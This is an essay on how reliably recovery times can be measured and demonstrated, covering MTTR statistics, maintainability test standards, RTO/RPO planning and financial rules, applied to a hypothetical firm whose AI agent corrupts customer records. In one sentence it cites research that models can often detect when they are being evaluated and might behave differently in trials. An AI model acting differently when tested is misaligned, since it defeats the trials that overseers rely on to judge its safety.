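4. He calculated the MTTR of each group and compared them, as a manager would compare the MTTR before and after buying a new tool.
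5. He repeated the experiment with fresh random splits, and recorded how often the comparison revealed the improvement.

The comparison was unreliable because one very long incident in the improved group could outweigh the 10% saved on all the others. A rough calculation from the curve for Company B puts the chance that the improved group has the longer MTTR at about 39% with 50 incidents in each group and about 25% with 300.

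Nash and her colleagues repeated the simulation with about 7,000 VOID incidents from nine or ten companies. She reported that MTTR got longer about a third of the time even though the incidents had become shorter. That figure comes from a talk and combines all the companies, but it agrees with the calculation for Company B.

Davidovič also found the opposite error, in which MTTR appears to improve or worsen when nothing has changed. Hochstein's blog post *MTTR* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) reproduces this with invented data. He drew 25 incident durations for each imaginary month from one fixed distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. A manager looking at the first twelve monthly averages would have seen a setback in month three, steady progress until month eight and a collapse in month twelve. The distribution has a much heavier tail than a lognormal. Hochstein believes real incident durations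 do too, but says his post contains no evidence for this.

Some critics concluded that organisations should stop using MTTR, and the VOID reports advise against collecting any averages of this kind. De Vesine and Luck (2025) say in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that MTTR produces spurious insights and perverse incentives for rare events such as incidents. Benninghoff agrees that the mean is misleading, but argues that durations can still reveal improvements if there are enough of them.

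He simulated incidents from a curve close to Company B's and compared geometric means, which average the logarithms of the durations and so give less weight to extreme ones. He counted an improvement as detected only if the improved group had the lower geometric mean and the difference was significant in a standard statistical test.

| Real reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
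|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | about 97% |

An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need 40 years of data before a change and 40 years after it to reliably detect a 10% reduction in incident durations. Benninghoff notes that 80 such organisations could gather the same amount of data in one year. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Davidovič also accepted that durations work as a measure when there is a great deal of data, as with hard-disk failures, or when the change is very large, such as an 80% reduction.

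Neither of them is much use to the firm for tracking its own progress. With about nine serious faults a year and σ at 1.5, comparing one year with the next would detect a halving of recovery times only about one time in seven. Pooling incidents from many firms that use the same agent would help, provided the firms had similar backups and staff.

The geometric mean also gives too little weight to the long recoveries that break a recoverability bound. Suppose a new automatic restore tool halves the firm's median recovery time to about 10 minutes but fails badly on unusual faults, so that σ rises from 1.5 to 2. The geometric mean falls by half, but the share of late recoveries rises from 4.7% to 5.5% and the ordinary mean rises to 1.2 hours.

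O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft's cloud engineers set goals for the time to mitigate an incident, switched to percentiles when data were sparse or had major outliers, and then studied the outliers individually. Percentiles don't solve the problem of small samples, because in a year with nine faults, the firm's 95th percentile is little more than its longest recovery. Davidovič found that the median and 95th percentile were also poor at detecting improvements. But checking the firm's bound requires counting the recoveries that took longer than 4 hours, not detecting a trend. Test design determines how many recoveries are needed for a convincing count.

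### Recovery times of AI services

Two studies of Microsoft's cloud describe how long AI services take to recover. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a system that runs language models and other AI models for customers. Time to mitigate is measured from the onset of the incident, so it includes the time before detection. The 75th percentile was about 32 hours in April and 49 hours in May.

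A quarter of these incidents therefore lasted longer than a day. If the firm's faults were similar, it would miss its 4-hour limit at least 25 times as often as its bound allows. About 74% of the incidents triggered an automatic alert before a customer complained, so slow detection probably doesn't explain most of the delay. Engineers made urgent changes to code or configuration in 28% of incidents, and these fixes took longest because the engineers had to validate them first. In nearly half the incidents, engineers only watched until the trouble passed.

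Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the rise in May to manual work, but it may also be chance. With around 50 incidents a month and a spread like Company B's, the 75th percentile would rise or fall by at least that much about one time in five, even if nothing had changed.

They report only the 50th and 75th percentiles, which they consider more useful for daily operations than extreme outliers. That is reasonable for people running the service, but it leaves out the tail, which a 99% bound depends on. The sample also contains no incidents from Microsoft's two most serious severity levels.

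*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, from June 2020 to February 2024, with an equal number from its other cloud services. Mean time to mitigate was about 72% longer for the generative-AI services, at 1.12 units compared with 0.65. Microsoft doesn't allow the researchers to publish the length of a unit, so people outside the company can't compare either figure with a 4-hour limit.

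The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. The mix of incidents could explain some of it, but generative-AI incidents took longer under every type of fix. People, rather than monitoring systems, reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. Of the automatic alerts, 11.0% were false for generative-AI services, compared with 3.8% for the others. Chen and colleagues think the monitoring tools were immature, since many were adapted from tools for other services, and 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024.

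Both studies record service failures, such as timeouts, overloaded processors and bad configurations, rather than harm done by a model's actions. Chen and colleagues come closest with a category called invalid inference, which covers 14.5% of the serious incidents they studied in depth. In these incidents the service returned an answer without reporting an error, but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Even here, the measured repair time ends when the service is working properly again, so it excludes any cleanup by customers who acted on a bad answer.

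An outage at the model's supplier may even be harmless, because the firm's agent can't merge any records without its model. The firm's bound concerns what the agent did while everything was running. These studies are useful mainly as a warning that a large supplier with automatic monitoring can take more than a day to fix familiar technical faults.

### How far a percentile can be trusted

A percentile bound can be used for AI agents because it makes sense even when some recoveries never finish. If even a small share of faults is permanent, the mean recovery time is infinite, but the firm can still count those faults as late under a percentile bound. It can also count an ongoing recovery as late once 4 hours have passed, whereas it can't calculate the mean until every recovery has ended.

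Counting late recoveries requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the count must include enough slow ones to be informative. The firm would need about 1,000 serious faults, or 114 years of operation, to expect ten recoveries slower than its 99th percentile. Engineers are tempted to fit a curve to the records they have and read the extreme percentiles from it.

A small change to the lognormal system with σ at 1.5 shows the risk. The fastest 99% of recoveries stay the same, but the slowest 1% now follow a power law, a distribution with a heavier tail, so that each doubling of the duration cuts the chance of exceeding it by a factor of 2.8. The share finished within 4 hours stays at 95.3%, and the mean rises only to about 1.1 hours. But the 99.9th percentile rises from 33 hours to 49, and the 99.99th from three and a half days to nine and a half. The firm could not use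 its records to tell the two systems apart within any useful time.

Extrapolation is even riskier for an agent, because its faults may differ greatly in kind. Suppose staff can fix 97% of serious faults by restoring a backup, which takes half an hour on average. For the other 3%, they have to rebuild orders by hand from emails and bank records, which takes about 17 hours. The overall mean is one hour. In roughly three years out of four, the firm would record no rebuilds at all. An engineer who fitted an exponential curve to the records from such a year would predict that 99.97% of recoveries finish within 4 hours. If every rebuild takes more than 4 hours, the true figure is about 97%.

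Additional ordinary restores would make that engineer's estimate more precise but no more accurate. To learn that rebuilds can happen, she would have to examine what the agent can change and what the backups leave out.

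## Proving a recovery claim by trial

Instead of waiting for faults, the firm's engineers can cause them in a copy of the database and time how long staff take to recover it. A demonstration test is a planned set of such trials with a pass rule. The Safety and Reliability Society's *Maintainability Demonstration*, part of a British manual for defence engineers, places the test at the end of development, for cases where analysis and design reviews can't provide enough evidence about repair times.

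### Inducing faults and timing repairs

The best-known procedure is the US Department of Defense's *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (MIL-STD-471A, 1973), which replaced a 1966 version. Testers use natural failures if enough will occur during the test. Otherwise, they induce failures by fitting faulty parts, misaligning components or shorting circuits.

1. Engineers list the repair tasks for each unit of the equipment. They estimate how often each task will arise from the failure rate, the number of units and the share of time each unit is in use.
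2. They group tasks that involve similar work and take similar times. No estimated time in a group may exceed the shortest by more than 50%.
3. They share out the trials in proportion to expected frequency. In an example with a radar and 50 trials, a group that accounts for 17.8% of repairs gets nine trials, and a group that accounts for 1.3% gets one.
4. They prepare a pool at least four times the size of the sample, and the test team draws the actual tasks at random just before the demonstration. Another random draw picks the failure mode, such as an open or a short circuit.
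5. The team checks that the equipment works, then inserts the fault out of the technician's sight. A substituted part must look like one that failed normally, and the team hides any tools or spares that would give the fault away.
6. A technician with ordinary training finds and repairs the fault while observers time each stage. The team then checks that the equipment works again.
7. The team compares the recorded times with the pass rule.

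Observers record how long the technician waits for tools and parts, but they count that time against the contractor only if the design affects it. If the technician finds an error in the manual, the team stops the trial, has the manual corrected and repeats the task.

The time charged to the contractor therefore covers little more than repair work, like the downtime in inherent availability. It also excludes detection, because the technician arrives knowing that something is wrong. To measure its full recovery time, the firm would have to induce faults without warning its staff and start timing immediately.

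### A pass rule in full

The standard contains eleven test methods. Method 1 tests the mean repair time. The buyer specifies a desired mean, μ₀, and the worst tolerable mean, μ₁, which are 30 and 45 minutes in the standard's example. The producer's risk, α, is the probability that the test rejects equipment whose true mean is 30 minutes. The consumer's risk, β, is the probability that it accepts equipment whose true mean is 45 minutes. Both risks are 0.05 in the example.

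One version of the method assumes that repair times are lognormal and that engineers have a good prior estimate of σ², the variance of their logarithms. The number of repairs needed is then

n = (Z_α μ₀ + Z_β μ₁)² × (e^(σ²) − 1) / (μ₁ − μ₀)²

where Z_α and Z_β are multipliers from the normal distribution, about 1.65 for a risk of 0.05. With σ² at 0.6, the buyer needs 56 repairs. The equipment passes if

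average repair time ≤ μ₀ + Z_α × d / √n

where d is the standard deviation of the 56 recorded times. If d is about 27 minutes, as the lognormal assumption predicts, the limit is 36 minutes. Equipment with a true mean of 40 minutes, well above the desired 30, still has a 21% chance of passing.

The Safety and Reliability Society's *Maintainability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of the same British manual (GR-77), gives an example with a desired mean of 30 minutes, a worst tolerable mean of 60, and producer's and consumer's risks both at 0.10. A wider gap between the two means reduces the number of repairs the test needs. With the same formula and the same σ², 13 would be enough, although the 1973 standard sets a minimum of 30. In return, the buyer accepts a 10% chance that equipment with a mean repair time of 60 minutes, twice the desired value, will pass. The chapter regards accepting bad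 equipment as usually the worse error, but for a fixed number of trials, reducing the consumer's risk raises the producer's.

A good mean can hide slow repairs, so the firm needs a test on a percentile. Method 2 provides one, again assuming lognormal times:

n = (1 + Z_p²/2) × σ² × ((Z_α + Z_β) / (ln T₁ − ln T₀))²

Here T₀ and T₁ are the desired and worst tolerable values of the percentile, and Z_p is the normal multiplier for that percentile. In the standard's example for the 95th percentile, T₀ is 1.5 hours, T₁ is 2 hours, both risks are 0.10 and σ² is 1. The test requires 187 repairs.

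The firm's T₁ is 4 hours at the 99th percentile. If its engineers aim for 2 hours, know that σ² is close to 1 and set both risks at 0.05, they need about 84 recoveries. On average, fewer than one of these would be among the slowest 1%, so the test estimates the slow recoveries mainly from the ordinary ones. This is reasonable only if a single lognormal distribution describes both.

### Tests that assume no curve

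The Department of Defense tells engineers to use a distribution-free method if they doubt that repair times follow a lognormal distribution, because otherwise the actual risks may differ from the stated ones. Its example is equipment with extensive built-in diagnostics. For such equipment, the Safety and Reliability Society recommends statistically testing the shape of the distribution.

Method 3 makes no assumption about the shape of the repair-time distribution. Testers count the repairs that exceed a time limit and accept the equipment if the count is no higher than a set acceptance number. Suppose 5% of repairs exceed the limit in good equipment and 20% do in the worst tolerable equipment. For a 10% risk of rejecting the good equipment (the producer's risk) and a 5% risk of accepting the worst tolerable equipment (the consumer's risk), testers time 48 repairs and accept the equipment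 if no more than four exceed the limit.

The firm should use this kind of test, because one lognormal curve is unlikely to fit both its quick restores and its slow manual rebuilds. It would need 628 recoveries, of which no more than two could be late, to distinguish the same good and bad systems with the same risks as in the 84-recovery test, which needs fewer trials because it assumes lognormal recovery times.

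### Demonstrating availability

A test that induces faults can't measure how often they occur naturally. An availability demonstration measures failures and repairs together, so the equipment has to run until it fails on its own. If a serious fault occurred once every 1,000 hours, the firm would wait about three and a half years for 30 faults, whereas it could induce 30 and recover from them in a working week.

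The statistical plans in the Safety and Reliability Society's *Availability Demonstration* also assume that the equipment has only two states, up and down, that working periods follow an exponential distribution, and that repair times follow a gamma distribution, which approximates the lognormal. The test can run for a fixed time, run until a fixed number of failures, or stop as soon as the results favour one decision strongly enough.

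Very reliable equipment may hardly fail during the test, so the society advises the buyer and contractor to agree beforehand on what to do if that happens. They can test smaller parts of the equipment separately, but good equipment then has more chances to fail a test by bad luck. With ten such tests, each with a 10% producer's risk, good equipment has a 65% chance of failing at least one.

Availability demonstrations also come late, because they need finished, integrated systems. Walker (2013) explains in *A cost model for managing producer and consumer risk in availability demonstration* that by then the pressure to put the system into service often takes priority. Cutting the test short raises both the producer's and the consumer's risk. In Walker's simulations, tests that ended after a fixed number of failures came closest to their intended risks, but on average they took two and a half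 times as long as the quickest kind.

A less demanding approach is to test the time between failures and the repair time separately. *The Robust Classical MTBF Test* (Roltsch, 2024) describes the usual test for time between failures, in which a system runs for a set period and passes if it fails no more than a permitted number of times. If the firm requires at least 1,000 hours between failures, aims for 2,000, and allows a risk of about 20% both of accepting a bad system and of rejecting a good one, the test lasts 7,906 hours, or about eleven months. It permits up to five failures, so a system can pass without failing at all. Roltsch notes that engineers can combine this result with a repair demonstration and estimates of other delays to calculate a minimum figure for operational availability.

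### Which standards are still in force

The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-471A in June 1995 and kept its contents as a handbook, according to the standards seller Document Center's *MIL-STD-471 Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation*. Government contracts can't cite the handbook as a requirement. A broader guidance handbook, MIL-HDBK-470A, replaced it in 1997, and Document Center's *MIL-HDBK-470 Designing and Developing Maintainable Products and Systems, Volume I* lists MIL-HDBK-470A as current and last validated in August 2024. The corresponding handbook for reliability tests, MIL-HDBK-781, is also active only as guidance, as Roltsch notes.

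In Britain, the Ministry of Defence (2016) recommended GR-77 as best practice in a policy document now marked "legacy". GR-77 reprints the American test methods. The mathematics is still as valid as it was in 1973, but a firm that wants to bind a supplier to one of these tests has to write the test into its own contract.

### Counting flawless recoveries

The simplest distribution-free test allows no late recoveries at all. Suppose the true probability of recovering on time is only p, the lowest value that the firm would accept. If trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A worse system has an even smaller chance. To keep the consumer's risk at or below β, the firm needs pⁿ ≤ β. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(p) is negative, gives

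n ≥ ln(β) / ln(p)

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05. The last two columns of the table use the firm's one-hour mean recovery and its natural rate of faults.

| Required probability of recovery within 4 hours | Flawless recoveries needed | Time to run them one after another, day and night | Time to collect them from natural faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 299 | 12 days | 34 years |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4 months | 342 years |
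| 0.999999 | about 3 million | 342 years | 342,000 years |

Each extra nine multiplies the work by ten. As a rough guide, n is three divided by the permitted share of late recoveries.

A supplier can easily fail this test with a database that meets the firm's requirement. A database that recovers on time 99.5% of the time, and so is late half as often as the firm allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials. To have a 95% chance, it could be late no more than about once in 5,800 recoveries. The firm could allow one late recovery in 473 trials, or two in 628, without increasing its risk of accepting a database that falls short. It could also accept more risk. Roltsch says US government tests often use 80% confidence to save money, and at that level 161 flawless recoveries would be enough.

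Showing that permanent loss is rare enough takes far more trials than showing that late recovery is. To support the earlier limit of one permanent fault in 8,800 with 95% confidence, the firm would need about 26,000 recoveries without a permanent loss, which would take three years of continuous one-hour trials. Engineers could test many copies of the database in parallel, but they would also need many teams of staff, because people take part in the recovery.

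### Very high dependability

In 1993, two papers argued that this arithmetic sets a practical limit on what anyone can claim about critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, whose designers may aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, one computer would have to run for about 114,000 years before engineers could expect to see a failure, and 10,000 computers running side by side would need more than eleven years.

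Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid this much testing. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly a program becomes more reliable as programmers fix its bugs, but the trend would have to hold far beyond the data. They can also have separate teams write versions of the program, then run the versions together and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will very rarely fail together. But in earlier experiments, separately written programs had failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Showing that two versions are independent enough to support a very high reliability claim would take about as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

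Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with evidence. An assessor who begins with no useful knowledge of a system and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Similarly, if the firm's assessor began by treating every rate of late recoveries as equally likely, then after 299 flawless recoveries the probability that the next 299 would also be flawless would be almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other kinds of evidence would let engineers support claims of higher dependability, but not of ultrahigh dependability.

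Their argument is about extreme claims, so the firm could still support its 0.99 by trial. But when a failure would be so serious that even one in a million is too many, no realistic programme of trials could support the claim alone.

### What can supplement trials

One reply is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. They may know how the restore tool works or have records from similar systems. But it is hard to turn that knowledge into a prior belief that other people will accept. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues asked an expert for only a limited statement of belief and assumed the worst about everything she did not specify.

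Suppose that, before any trials, an engineer is 90% confident that at most one recovery in 1,000 is late. The worst case for the remaining 10% is a late rate just above the permitted 1%, because such a system breaks the bound but is hard to catch. After n flawless recoveries, her confidence that the system meets the bound is at least

θ × 0.999ⁿ / (θ × 0.999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.99ⁿ)

where θ is her initial confidence, here 0.9. She reaches 95% after 83 recoveries. If θ is 0.8 she needs 173, and if it is 0.5 she needs 326. The last figure is higher than 299 because she is answering a harder question. The zero-failure rule limits the chance that a bad system passes, whereas her 95% is the probability that this system is good.

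The saving therefore comes from the engineer's prior confidence, and an auditor should examine her reasons for it as carefully as the trials. The method also doesn't overcome the limit for extreme claims. If she were 90% confident of one late recovery in ten million and wanted 95% confidence of no more than one in a million, she would still need about 830,000 flawless recoveries.

Guaranteed-safe AI takes another approach, which is to prove the property within a model. A proof can cover every possible input, including those testers would never think to try. The firm's engineers might prove that the restore tool always reproduces the last clean copy, whatever the agent has written to the database since. They could then use trials to check the proof's assumptions, for example that the backup disks are readable.

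This is a good division of labour, but the trials still limit the final claim. If the disks are unreadable in one recovery out of 1,000 and the firm has no other copy, it can recover on time in at most 99.9% of cases, however good the proof is. To show by trial alone that the disks fail less than once in a million recoveries, the firm would again need about three million successes.

### Trials of an AI agent

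Choosing faults in proportion to their frequency works when engineers know the frequencies. For a radar, they can use the parts list and failure rates, but a new agent has no list of possible mistakes and no history of past ones. Suppose 3% of the agent's faults lead to a late rebuild by hand, as before, but the engineers estimate 0.3%. If they draw 299 faults at random according to their estimate, there is a 41% chance that the sample contains no rebuilds and the firm accepts a system with three times the permitted share of late recoveries. With the correct frequencies, the chance would be about one in 9,000. If nobody has thought of the fault, the sample can't include it.

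A trial may also omit some of the worst faults for safety reasons. The Department of Defense forbids testers to insert faulty parts where this could cause extensive damage to the equipment. The firm can safely test the loss of its database by letting an agent destroy copies of the database and its backups, but it can't make test copies of customers' trust or of parcels that have left the warehouse.

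The Safety and Reliability Society warns that different ways of causing the same failure can produce different symptoms, and so change the repair time. For example, a test script that merges 500 customers' records in one second leaves an obvious burst of activity in the logs, while an agent that merges a few records an hour, among thousands of correct changes, could go unnoticed for days.

The trials may also not be independent. Staff who have just repaired ten bad merges will recognise the eleventh, so recovery looks better in later trials than it would after a real fault. The 1973 standard reduces this problem in fixed-sample tests by normally using each selected task only once. Trials with copies of an agent may not be independent either, because the copies share a model and may repeat the same mistake in the same circumstances. If the engineers run 30 different faults ten times each,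 and the repeats always turn out like the original, 300 successes provide only as much evidence as 30. Thirty successes support a probability of about 0.90 at 95% confidence, well below the firm's 0.99.

The standard hides induced faults from the technician, but the firm might have to hide the whole trial from the agent. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so an AI system could behave differently during a trial.

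Even a sound trial record may not stay valid for long. The Safety and Reliability Society's *Practical Demonstration of R&M* describes demonstrations as important again after a major modification or a change in use. Roltsch goes further for software and treats each fix as a new configuration. Under MIL-STD-471A, a contractor that corrects a fault must retest the corrected portion and anything else the correction affects. Engineers can usually work out which parts of a radar those are. When a supplier retrains a model, the model's behaviour may change anywhere, so the firm can't easily identify a portion that doesn't need retesting.

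If the firm keeps the same restore tool and backups, its old measurements of restore time are still valid. But a new agent may make different mistakes, and staff may take more or less time to notice them, so the old trials no longer represent the faults the firm will face. If changing the agent reduces the engineer's initial confidence from 90% to 50%, she needs 326 flawless recoveries instead of 83. At one hour each, 326 recoveries take about eight working weeks, so a firm that replaced its agent every three months would spend more than half of that time testing each version.

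## Recovery time and recovery point objectives: how they are set, exercised and supervised

Disaster-recovery planners start from the harm an outage would cause, because an organisation cannot destroy its data centre 299 times to prove that it can recover. They decide the longest outage the organisation could tolerate, buy equipment to recover within that time, and rehearse the recovery perhaps once a year.

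### From harm to hours

A business impact analysis is a study of what an organisation loses while a system is down. NIST divides it into three steps. The planner first lists the work that depends on the system and agrees with managers how long each process could stop. She then identifies what each process needs, such as staff, servers, software and records, and finally ranks those resources in the order staff should restore them. In NIST's invented example, invoicing can stop for 72 hours, budgeting for 36 and preparing reports for 30. The servers and desktop computers that support these processes have recovery time objectives of 12 to 36 hours.

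The figures for invoicing and budgeting are maximum tolerable downtimes. NIST defines this as the total outage that the system's owner is willing to accept. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines its own version as the time it would take for the harm to become unacceptable. The *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026) from CPMI-IOSCO, two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, gives both definitions. An owner can lengthen NIST's figure by agreeing to a longer outage, whereas ISO's is an estimate that can be wrong. Suppose a van collects the day's parcels from the firm's warehouse at 15:30. The merged records would then do unacceptable harm 90 minutes after the onset, even if the managers had accepted 4 hours.

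NIST suggests choosing an RTO by drawing two curves. The cost of an outage rises with its length, while the cost of the recovery arrangements falls as the permitted time gets longer. NIST places the best choice where the curves cross, but the best choice is the RTO with the lowest total cost, which may be elsewhere. A bigger difficulty is deciding whose costs to count.

Suppose the firm now spends $12,000 a year on one-hour recovery, and six-minute recovery would cost $60,000 a year. Each hour of outage costs the firm $500. With nine faults a year, its total cost is $16,500 with one-hour recovery and $60,450 with six-minute recovery, so it keeps one-hour recovery. If its customers together lose another $6,000 an hour, the totals become $70,500 and $65,850. Six-minute recovery is then cheaper overall, so managers who count only the firm's own losses will choose too long an RTO.

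NIST mostly leaves system owners to set their own recovery objectives. Functions that the US government considers essential to its own continuity are an exception and must be running again within 12 hours. For other systems, the potential harm from an outage guides how much to spend on recovery. A low-impact system may need only tape backups and a cold site, which is a room with power and network connections but no computers. For a high-impact system, NIST suggests a mirror, which copies every change as it happens, and a hot site, which already has equipment and staff.

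### When the clock starts and stops

The RTO has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because restoring a system doesn't finish the work. Staff still have to check the data and redo whatever the restore wiped out, which planners call work recovery time. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity* adds the two together to get the maximum tolerable downtime. CPMI-IOSCO note that the total usually also takes in the time to detect the problem and decide what to do:

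maximum tolerable downtime ≥ detection + decision + RTO + work recovery

In these terms the firm's 4 hours are a maximum tolerable downtime, because they run from the onset of the fault to the return to an acceptable state. If detection takes 25 minutes, the decision to restore takes 10, and checking and re-entering orders takes an hour, the engineers have 2 hours 25 minutes left for the restore itself.

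Detection time is the unreliable term in this sum, because nobody can promise when a clerk will spot a stranger's name on an order. If she spots it three hours after the onset, the firm will miss the 4-hour limit even with an instant restore. The firm could still miss the limit often even if its engineers met a restore target of 2 hours 25 minutes every time.

This is easy to overlook because NIST defines the RTO as a limit on how long a resource can remain unavailable. The database was available throughout the 25 minutes in which the agent was merging records, so on a literal reading the clock started only when staff closed the database to repair it. An auditor who wants to use an RTO as evidence for a recoverability bound should therefore ask for a separate limit on detection time and ask which event starts each clock.

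### Backup arithmetic

TechTarget says that in most organisations the RPO equals the time between backups. This is slightly too optimistic, because a backup cannot be used until it is complete.

Suppose the firm starts a backup every six hours, at midnight, 06:00, noon and 18:00, and each takes an hour. The midnight copy shows the database as it stood at midnight, and staff can use it from 01:00. If the disks fail at 06:59, the 06:00 copy is unfinished and the firm has to go back to midnight. It loses almost seven hours of work:

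largest loss = time between backups + time to complete one

The smallest loss is one hour, when a failure happens just after a backup finishes. If failures happen at random moments, the average loss is 4 hours. In one failure in six, the firm would lose more than six hours of work and so miss a six-hour RPO, even if no one had made a mistake.

A copy in the same building also doesn't protect the firm against a fire. NIST advises planners to store copies far enough away that one disaster is unlikely to hit both sites. Suppose a courier collects the newest finished copy, the one from 06:00, at noon each day. If a fire broke out just before the next noon, the firm would lose nearly 30 hours of work, even though it makes four backups a day.

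When data is corrupted, the time taken to detect the corruption adds to the loss, as it did with the merged records. To meet its 30-minute RPO with the same 25-minute delay, the firm would need a clean copy made no more than five minutes before the corruption began.

With longer detection delays, the firm may have no clean copy at all. Suppose nobody notices the bad merges for three days. The last clean copy was up to seven hours old at the onset, so it is up to 79 hours old when they are noticed. A firm that keeps only its latest eight copies, covering two days, will find the bad merges in every one. The firm has to keep each copy for more than seven hours longer than the longest detection delay it wants to survive.

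Many organisations save space by keeping fewer of their old copies. If the firm keeps every copy for a week and then only one per week, a fault that staff notice after 20 days could force it to restore a copy about 27 days old. Staff may be able to rebuild some of the lost orders from payment records, but the time this takes counts against the tolerable downtime.

Mirroring protects only against the loss of equipment. If a fire destroys one of two mirrored databases, the firm loses at most a few seconds of work. But when the agent merges the wrong customer records, the same error is copied to the mirror a moment later, leaving no earlier state to restore. The firm therefore needs a separate RPO for each kind of failure.

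Old copies also need protection from later changes. CPMI-IOSCO describe write-once storage, in which even an administrator can't alter or delete a record before a set date. They caution that such storage doesn't guarantee the stored data were correct or that staff can restore them. For the same reason, NIST advises testing backup tapes regularly.

### Exercises and certificates

An RTO is only a target, so organisations test it with exercises. NIST matches the kind of exercise to the harm an outage could do.

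| Exercise | What staff do | Where NIST recommends it | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss their roles in an imagined emergency | Low-impact systems | Whether anything can be restored |
| Functional | Carry out their duties in a simulation, including a restore from backup | Moderate-impact systems | Whether another site can take over the work |
| Full-scale functional | Move the system to its alternate site, then recover it fully to a known state | High-impact systems | How staff respond to a fault that nobody has announced |

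NIST lets each organisation decide how often to test its plan, though its sample policy calls for a test every year. After each exercise, staff write a report and use its lessons to update the plan. CPMI-IOSCO suggest recording detection, response and recovery times, which the firm could compare with its bound.

Ten successful annual exercises in a row would show only that the probability of recovery is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. Exercises are better for finding errors in a plan, such as an old telephone number or a missing password, than for estimating a probability. NIST says staff should be trained well enough to work without the written plan, because they may not have access to it in the first few hours of a disruption.

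Like a maintainability demonstration, even a full-scale exercise usually omits detection. It also takes place when other firms are not recovering from disasters of their own, so it does not test competition for shared resources. NIST cautions that a company renting out alternate sites may have promised the same site to several customers, who could all need it at once in a regional disaster. The firm's agent creates a similar risk. If a thousand firms use the same model and it misinterprets the same kind of instruction at all of them on the same afternoon, the specialists who repair databases will be in short supply.

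External auditors can certify an organisation against ISO 22301, the international standard for managing business continuity. They check whether the organisation analyses impacts, maintains plans, runs exercises and acts on the results. The organisation still chooses its own RTOs. The certificate is evidence of a competent planning process, but it provides little evidence about whether 99% of recoveries would finish within 4 hours.

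### Recovery times in financial regulation

Governments have made recovery times legally binding in finance, where one firm's outage can stop thousands of others from paying their debts. Their rules differ on who sets the required recovery time.

| Rule | Who sets the number | Who checks it | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour rule for financial market infrastructures | International committees, with the same figure for everyone | National central banks and securities regulators | The operator falls back on contingency procedures; penalties depend on national law |
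| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Each financial firm, for each function | The firm's management, then its supervisor | Supervisors can order improvements and impose penalties |
| UK impact tolerances | Each financial firm, for each important service | The firm's board, then its regulator | The regulator can demand improvements or take enforcement action |

The 2012 Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures, which cover payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories, call for critical systems to resume within two hours of a disruption. That target suits a power cut or a flood, when the operator can switch to another site. After a cyberattack, however, the other site may hold a copy of the same corrupted data, and a quick switch would put that copy into use.

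CPMI-IOSCO's *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) kept the two-hour recovery target but qualified it. According to iTnews' *Regulators demand clearing houses recover from a hack within two hours*, operators had to design their systems for "safe resumption" within two hours and also plan for missing that target. Operators had until June 2017 to produce concrete plans. The committees later assessed 37 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions as of February 2021. The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights "Serious" Cyber Security Concern in FMIs* reported that a small number still had no cyber recovery plan designed to meet the target. The committees saw only anonymised results, so outsiders can't tell which operators these were.

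The voluntary 2026 toolkit explains the qualification in more detail. An operator that resumes within two hours may return to the vulnerable state in which the attack occurred. Before resuming, it should remove the cause completely, check the restored data and confirm that the attack hasn't spread to connected organisations. If this takes too long, the operator can still try to settle the day's payments by extending its hours, processing the most urgent transactions first or doing part of the work by hand.

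The toolkit also describes two ways to repair corrupted data. In a fix-backward recovery, the operator returns everything to the "golden point", the last state it knows to be clean, and then reconciles its records with those of its customers. In a fix-forward recovery, it corrects the live data and keeps working in a system it doesn't yet fully trust. The firm fixed backward when it restored the copy from 13:45. If its engineers had known every bad merge, they could have fixed forward by separating those customers again, without losing any genuine orders. But if they had missed a merge, a customer's address would have remained exposed to a stranger.

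The qualification matters for AI recovery because restoring the database doesn't correct the agent. If the firm reopens the database at 15:00 with the same agent, instruction and permissions, the agent may start merging customers again at 15:01. A firm under pressure to meet a 4-hour limit has a reason to reopen the database this way. A recoverability bound should therefore define an acceptable state to exclude an immediate repeat, for example by requiring the database to stay correct for a day after it is restored.

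DORA has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. Recital 50, as reproduced on the legal reference site Springlex, lets each firm choose its own recovery objectives but requires it to assess how an outage would affect the wider market. This partly corrects the tendency of firms to count only their own losses. Article 12, as reproduced on the compliance site Cyberday, also requires the objectives to ensure that the firm meets its agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios.

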